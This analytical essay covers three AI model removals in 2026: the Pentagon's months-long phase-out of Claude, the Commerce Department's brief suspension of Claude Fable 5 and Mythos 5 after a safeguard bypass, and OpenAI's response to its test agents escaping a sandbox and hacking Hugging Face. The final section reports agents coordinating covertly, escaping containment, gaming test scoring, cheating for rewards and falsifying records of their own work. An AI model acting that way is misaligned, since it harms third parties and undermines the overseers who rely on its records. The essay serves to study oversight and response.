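The formal designations followed on 3 March. Anthropic received two letters the next day, each relying on a different law, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), a note for government contractors by the law firm Wiley. The Pentagon announced on 5 March that the designation was "effective immediately", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic (2026) states in a brief to the appeals court that it didn't receive the written determination until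 19 March, ten days after it sued.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, put the order into practice in a signed memo to senior commanders. (Journalists who saw the memo date it 6 March, and Lin dates it 5 March.) Davies gave them 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, and gave contractors the same time to stop using them on defence work. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Units requesting an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

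Davies also told officials to begin the removal with the systems behind the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). This order of priority conflicts with the exemption. If Anthropic might sabotage its software, the most critical systems are the worst places to leave it, but commanders can also most easily argue there that they have no alternative. Franklin Turner, a lawyer for government contractors, expected a flurry of requests for exemptions.

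On 2 April, Davies issued a second, almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense obtained a copy, and its *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports one important difference: Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

| Order | Deadline for removal | Days after 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | 27 August | 181 |
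| First memo, 6 March | 2 September | 187 |
| Second memo, 2 April | 29 September | 214 |

The second memo probably had more to do with the courts than with any trouble replacing Claude. Lin's injunction against the orders of 27 February and one of the two designations took effect on 2 April, but it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. A memo that ordered the removal without calling Anthropic a risk would comply with the injunction. If this reading is right, the lawsuit caused about four weeks of the delay.

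### Why removal took months

*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, reports that replacing the model will take minutes but retraining the people who rely on it will take much longer. A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosts Claude on secure military networks, told the magazine that it was simple to take one model out and install another.

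A new model also needs approval before it can run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon moved most of its work in about six months. Like the German chemical industry in 2022, a contractor who works with the existing systems may overestimate how hard they are to change. Wartime urgency may also have shortened the reviews.

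Much of the work was in software built around Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps commanders choose targets, used prompts and automated workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source familiar with the system said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Some developers stood to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One official said staff were going back to Microsoft Excel for some tasks Claude had done.

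Experienced users also know where a model tends to go wrong. Kahn worried that after the change they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Users with the most elaborate workflows would have the most to relearn.

The removal became harder when the United States attacked Iran the day after Trump's order. Futurism's *Killer Claude* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude to select targets there within hours of the ban. Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and it couldn't fire weapons. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to another model,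 according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The Marine Corps needed less time. On 20 March a Marine colonel told Janes that the Marines wouldn't be using Claude in Maven. They may have depended on Claude less than the commands running the air campaign did.

### Users who waited for a settlement

Many of the people who had to remove Claude thought the order was a mistake. One IT contractor told Reuters that career technology staff at the Pentagon hated the decision because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. The contractor considered Claude the best model and said that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues as "slow-rolling" the replacement while they kept building workflows with Claude. Another official said staff were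 complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

Some people expected the ban to be temporary. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the removal, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to OpenAI, Google or xAI and withdrawing from Claude in a way that would let them return quickly.

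It was a sensible bet. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it. Rusal's customers had faced much the same choice in 2018, but the Pentagon's users were government employees, so their stalling delayed the government's own decision.

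The chain of command was slow too. The Air Force issued its order on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo, though the order was less than a page long. Seven weeks after that, on 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors and told them to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, and the rest could have learned of the removal from the news. But the letter went out 98 days into the 152 between the second memo and the laboratory's deadline.

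Contractors then had to find out where they used Claude. Software firms buy from one another, so a company may not know that a program it relies on sends requests to Anthropic. The extent of the ban was also unclear. Hegseth's post forbade contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but according to Wiley, the government conceded in court that they could use Claude for other customers. It also conceded that the designation Lin was considering didn't stop them from using Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon could forbid that in other ways. The laboratory nevertheless asked its contractors to report Anthropic products anywhere in their systems.

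### The last months

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on classified networks. It later added limits on surveillance much like those Anthropic had asked for, after protests from the public and its own staff. Installing a replacement for Claude took much longer than signing the agreement. In June, when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in a separate action, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

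On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that the Pentagon would finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC reported that use of Claude ended at the start of October, and its sources said that Claude had still been in Maven only days earlier. Michael may have meant only the main functions, and the BBC's sources may have seen leftover workflows. As the official responsible for the project, Michael also had an obvious reason to describe it as nearly finished. The two accounts differ little on when the whole removal ended, but Michael's would make the execution delay several months shorter for Maven, the system in which Claude was most deeply embedded.

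Officials also disagreed about how good the replacements were. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That difference partly reflects the limits of GenAI.mil, where the official couldn't build agents or connect the model to email, so it doesn't show that Claude was the better model.

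### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might use it to sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic could challenge its use in an ordinary federal court and chose Northern California. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, and Anthropic had to challenge its use in the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

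| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern California | Temporarily blocks the February orders and the § 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Declines to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continues |
| 27 August | Northern California | Strikes down the orders and the § 3252 designation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the § 4713 designation, 2–1 |

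The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. Michael argued that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. The memo also cited Anthropic's hostile tone in the press and an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

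Anthropic replied that it couldn't access Claude once it was on military systems. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud companies test each new version before they install it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and later said its real worry was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its remaining objection was that it didn't trust the company.

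Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to answer the accusations first. She also held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded presidential powers and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) quotes her conclusion that the broad measures were "illegal and baseless".

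The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it weighed a fairly limited financial loss to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It still agreed that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges, and it heard the case quickly. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within the law and the Constitution. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the risk that a heavily restricted model could shut down during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

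The majority's worry has some basis, since a model's training can make it refuse a request regardless of what its maker wants at the time. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the federal disease-control agency until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But an overly cautious model is a different danger from a company sabotaging its customer, and the Pentagon could have dealt with excessive caution by testing Claude or buying another product.

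The two judgments can both stand because they concern different laws, though they differ on why the government acted. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. The government had also appealed the March injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The August ruling removed the legal basis for the ban on civilian agencies' use of Claude, which they had been free to use since the spring. The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under § 4713.

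### What kind of delay this was

Hegseth went from an ultimatum to an order in three days. The recognition delay can't be measured, because it isn't clear that the Pentagon ever recognised a danger. Its records contain no concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before 2 March, three days after Hegseth ordered the designation. Even the D.C. Circuit judges, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), wrote in April that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation. Carrying out the decision then took seven months, whereas with Russian gas most of the delay came before the decision.

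Lin thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, citing the threat to compel supply, the email of 4 March and the talks about Mythos. These are good reasons to doubt that the government feared sabotage. Its use of Claude for further months would have been weaker evidence, because Europe kept buying gas from a state it considered hostile.

The phase-out fits the government's later argument about poisoned updates. If only future versions are dangerous, the Pentagon can refuse all updates immediately and take its time replacing the version it has already tested. But the phase-out doesn't fit the original fear that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, since the Pentagon kept using Claude in a war.

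If a model were misaligned, the version already running would be the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that removing Claude would have done the Pentagon 300 units of harm in March and 90 seven months later, so that each month of waiting reduced the harm by 30. If a hostile model could do 1,000 units of harm a month by corrupting the choice of targets, waiting would be worthwhile only while the probability that it was hostile stayed below 3%. A military that seriously suspected the model itself would therefore have had much less reason to wait. It could have switched Claude off in minutes and let analysts work by hand until a replacement was ready. Nobody had to decide whether losing Claude that abruptly was acceptable, so the case is little evidence of how fast the Pentagon would act against a model it believed to be hostile.

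Seven months is also a poor estimate of how long the technical work takes. It includes time spent waiting for orders, the month or so that the lawsuit probably added, and stalling by people who doubted that the ban was necessary or would last. Someone convinced that Claude was dangerous would presumably have hurried. But the Pentagon also had help that it couldn't count on in a real emergency. Anthropic offered to assist with the move, and several competitors with comparable models were eager for the work.

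Some of the resistance would probably recur even if the danger were real. People who use a model every day would weigh an unproven suspicion against months of good results, and they would have the most work to redo if it were removed. The order to remove it would come through the same chain of command, perhaps based on evidence too secret to show them.

Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon now plans to keep several. That should make the next removal easier, provided staff can move their workflows between models and the Pentagon has approved the alternatives before it needs them.

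## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its networks, a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two newer Claude models worldwide in one evening. The sanctions on Rusal, though also abrupt, had given its customers 60 days.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to secure software.

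Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to say that people could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Officials then held calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to pull the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*).

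Until further notice, the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, and violations could bring criminal penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes the text). Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and business customers' software can pass on requests from employees Anthropic knows nothing about. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that night.

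| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Trusted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The public | The approved organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

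If the danger began with the launch, recognizing it took two or three days. The decision came about a day after Jassy's call, and the shutdown followed within hours.

The order came quickly partly because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that it had gone through no interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licences, but they did not have to approve the "is informed" letter that Lutnick used, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. A department that used the models, or heard from allies who did, therefore had no formal veto. Hungary, by contrast, could delay the European oil embargo for a month.

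### The dispute over the finding

Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter didn't describe the evidence for this fear. Kessler later said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a telephone call.

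The White House had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a few weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew that access. The White House adviser David Sacks said that when Amazon's report arrived, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem.

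Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without any bypass. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic believed that no developer could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow cases would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It also had reason to feel ambushed, because agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

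An administration official responded to the comparison with other models by saying that none of them exceeded Mythos's level of capability. This argument has some merit, because a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is stronger, even if the first person to exploit it finds nothing unusual. Anthropic replied that it had created a safety margin by setting Fable 5's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that block risky requests, to block many harmless requests as well. It said Amazon's method had got into this margin but not past it.

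Anthropic was defending its own product two weeks after confidentially filing for a stock market listing, so it had a strong incentive to play down the finding. But others could check its central claim, because it named the models that it said could match the result. The government's claim about what else the gap might allow was harder to test, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence for it.

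Amazon seems an unlikely source for the warning, since a company with so much money at stake might be expected to keep quiet or find the evidence unconvincing. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to The Irish Times, and Fortune (2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Jassy reportedly raised concerns about advanced models in general, and may not have expected the government to act against this one.

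### Why Anthropic could switch the models off so easily

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were *hosted* models. Customers sent requests over a network, while the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or a cloud company controlled. Anthropic could therefore end all use by refusing requests. It couldn't have done this at the Pentagon, where Claude ran on classified networks that the company couldn't access.

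Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to the models through their clouds. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether any provider was still routing requests to the suspended models. Even so, a handful of firms could cut off all ordinary access to the models.

The order was legally doubtful because export law covers the release of technology, and a customer who sends a question to Fable 5 never receives its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat such an exchange as a release, and notes that the Commerce Department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed at once. If it had kept the models running and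 gone to court, the shutdown might have taken weeks.

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. A business that had moved work to Fable 5 could move it back to Opus 4.8, although Greenberg Traurig warned that contracts, data rules or testing procedures might require checks before the switch.

### Three days of dependence

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Very few of them can have depended on it, since they had had only three days to build anything with it. The number of users is a poor measure of dependence when most of them had been able to do the same work the week before with something slightly worse.

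FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimates the damage by comparing forecasts made before and after the order. Its median forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. Claude Code, the programming tool, ran on older models that the order did not cover, and its revenue forecast rose slightly. But the low end of the forecast for Anthropic's market value after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, because investors now knew that the government could switch off the company's best product.

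These forecasts come from a single firm and concern Anthropic's losses rather than its customers'. They still fit what one would expect after three days. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* likewise argues that three days is too short to create the kind of dependence that affects a company's total revenue.

Security teams had a stronger claim that the suspension harmed them. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many companies with access to Mythos were using it to find flaws in their software and test their defences. The companies were trying to fix those flaws before attackers got equally good models. Every week without Mythos left them less time to do so, and an older model that missed the flaws couldn't make up for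 the loss.

Foreign users also had reason to complain, but Lutnick didn't answer to them. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The United States may lose business later if foreign customers buy elsewhere, but that risk would hardly have affected a decision made in a day.

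Some customers' responses may make the next cut-off harder. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that firms should plan for models to disappear at short notice, and might use open models that they can own. If a company runs such a model on its own machines, neither the developer nor the government can switch it off by closing a service.

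### What brought the models back

Complaints began immediately. On Sunday 14 June, cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, asking them to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The letter had more than 80 signatures according to early reports, and more than 100 according to later ones.

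Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on advanced AI. Most of its twelve questions were about evidence and procedure. The members asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to restore access.

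Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

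- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to supply computing power for joint research.

The company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and some users complained after 1 July that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

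The order of events suggests that the safety demand mattered more to the government than the customers' complaints. A US official said during the first weekend that fixing the bypass could end the dispute, and the controls ended after Anthropic fixed it. Lutnick had a new safeguard and a set of promises when he lifted the controls after 18 days, whereas Treasury had eased the Rusal sanctions before it won any concession. The settlement also left customers with a more restricted model than the one they had lost, which a government anxious to please them would not have sought.

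But the safety demand may not have been mainly technical. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier improved a system that the government's experts already thought well of. A source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios early on that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible. Lutnick may have wanted influence over future releases as much as a fix for this one.

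Both sides had other reasons to settle. The lawsuit could have produced a ruling that the department had no power over remote access to AI. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that Anthropic needed good relations with the government before it sold shares to the public.

Dependence may have had some influence on the partial return of Mythos 5, which came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards. Lutnick may simply have trusted the approved organisations to keep it away from foreign intelligence services, or he may have accepted that American defenders needed it most. Either reason would have led to the same list of approved organisations. Allies' needs evidently carried less weight, since the list included only American organisations even though allied countries had also lost a tool for their cyber defence.

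We can't separate these motives any further from this case, because customers weren't losing enough to put much pressure on the government. A firmer test would be a shutdown that did serious damage while the safety problem remained unsolved. If the government restored the model anyway, dependence would be the likely reason.

### The same order a year after launch

Some invented figures show how much the timing could matter. Suppose customers do AI-assisted work worth 1,000 units a day. Three days after launch, the new model does 2% of that work, and an older model can take it over at 80% of the value. A shutdown would lose 4 units a day, or 76 over 19 days. A year later, the new model does 70% of the work, and firms have designed so much around it that the older model recovers only half the value. The same shutdown would now lose 350 units a day, or 6,650 in total. Suppose also that the suspension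 would prevent 10,000 units of harm if the danger is real. The government should then act in the first week if the probability of danger is at least just under 1%, but after a year only if it is at least about 67%.

However, Mythos 5 arrived only two months after its predecessor, Mythos Preview, so by June 2027 many customers would probably have moved to something newer. Suspending one old version might then cause little disruption again. The disruption would depend on how many models were under suspicion. In June 2026 customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 because the order did not cover it. Even then, an order against every Claude model would have interrupted a great deal of established work.

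The type of danger also made a quick settlement possible. The government feared that people would misuse the models, and Anthropic could address that fear by blocking a particular technique. If officials had instead suspected that the model itself was pursuing hidden goals, a new classifier wouldn't have settled the question, and customers would have faced a suspension with no obvious end. It is unclear whether Lutnick would then have held out against firms that had a year's work to lose.

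Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. In October, Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). By then customers had been building on Fable 5 for three months, compared with three days at the time of the suspension.

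## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 because of what people might do with it. A month later, in July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as *agents*, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Many got out of the test environment, reached the internet and, without anyone telling them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI didn't notice for several days, and it took another five weeks to describe the event plainly as misalignment.

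### How long OpenAI took to notice

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network prompted an investigation, and on 20 July staff found evidence that their models were the intruders.

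The recognition delay was nine days, counted from the break-in, but OpenAI had earlier signs. In late May, about eight weeks before, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages it shouldn't have been able to send and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

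On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service. OpenAI treated this as a security incident, fixed the weaknesses it had found and cancelled the agents' credentials. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. Fixing known weaknesses is not enough if the model keeps looking for new ones. Somebody then has to stop the model, but OpenAI kept running it.

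OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an organisational reason for this. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't monitoring these tests. OpenAI later ran the current version of the software on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

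### From a security incident to misalignment

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, under the heading "Security". It called the break-in an unprecedented cyber incident and mentioned alignment only briefly, as one of several things to strengthen. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated. The next day it added that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing how the agents had behaved.

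Other people were already arguing about what to call the incident. Fortune (2026) discussed it as misalignment on 22 July. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called it a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers hadn't intended. The computer scientist Cal Newport disagreed in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, arguing that such test systems are built to get round restrictions and into servers, so the real fault was OpenAI's sloppiness. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, likewise said that the model "was doing what it was asked", according to the LessWrong post *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just*.

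That reading was reasonable in July but fits the later evidence badly. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff traced the behaviour to training runs in May. Willison (2026) turned the talk into a list of dates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Nobody had asked the first agent on the list that tried to get round its restrictions to hack anything. It was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open the files it needed.

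The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 later joined the attack, and the report quotes agents that joined despite recognising that it was outside their task. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were after the solutions. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsified parts. Because investigators rely on such records, falsifying them could make the next case harder to recognise.

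Newport's complaint about sloppiness still stands, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and some of the tasks were impossible. The investigation's three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change.

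In its own report the same day, OpenAI said that the models' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks, and named several patterns, including cheating to earn rewards and taking on goals from other agents. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company said in September it had first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, but had since learned that models resorting to misaligned strategies had driven it.

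OpenAI spent some of the five weeks between the first account and the August report on ordinary investigation. It had linked its models to the break-in only a day before it went public, and the transcripts were very long. But it was already familiar with the idea of misalignment. On 20 July it had published an essay in which it treated a different model's evasion of restrictions as an alignment problem. A security label also suits a company with products to sell, since it suggests a fault that a patch can fix. Nothing in the record shows that OpenAI chose the label for that reason, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, dropped it before the report came out. In August Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

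By September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models during training and testing. In some cases the models got past security controls. Others involved what OpenAI calls agent spam, unwanted posts on other people's websites. On 25 September OpenAI added that agents had posted images provided by users to image-hosting sites in 53 known instances. A week later it had informed more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). OpenAI still considered Hugging Face the most severe case.

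### What OpenAI switched off

OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem. The table combines its technical report with three shorter OpenAI statements from 2026: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*. Astra was the next model OpenAI planned to sell. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful work.

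| What | Stopped | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking test | 19–20 July | OpenAI later used its hardest tasks in simulated tests of Astra |
| The internal model mainly responsible, with its relatives | 23–29 July | Only case by case, with restricted networks, monitoring and review |
| Advanced models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Straight after the incident | Case by case, under new controls |
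| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the incident | After two weeks |
| The largest planned training run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August, under new safety requirements |
| Work on Astra without the stricter controls | 7 August | As each part met the requirements; OpenAI judged Astra fit for release on 1 September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as sold to the public | Not stopped | |

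OpenAI needed nine days to shut down everything in the responsible model's family, even though only a few of its own staff used the model. It told the public on 28 July that it had deactivated the model, then shut down the last version, a little-used one it had overlooked, on 29 July.

OpenAI reported that these pauses were very expensive and caused long delays to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Customers had to wait longer for Astra, but they lost very little because nobody had yet built a business on it.

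GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when agents running on it broke into a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. In late August OpenAI still described GPT-5.6 as commercially available and said the incident had not affected the availability of its products.

OpenAI kept Sol on sale because the public version has safeguards that the test version lacked. It found that the instructions and software around the public version could make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the hacking test. When OpenAI imitated the test without those safeguards, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials, and Astra in none. Ordinary users rarely give a model an impossible hacking task, so the real risk is presumably even lower. But OpenAI was testing its own products, and METR's investigation did not extend to checking such claims. Even a very low rate can also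 produce some incidents when a model does millions of tasks.

OpenAI also had to decide which related models to suspect. On 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI considered Astra a separate model because its later training was different, and went on preparing it for release. Treating Astra as separate may well be right, since later training shapes much of how a model behaves. But OpenAI was more cautious with the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and also stopped the models derived from it.

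### An earlier pause

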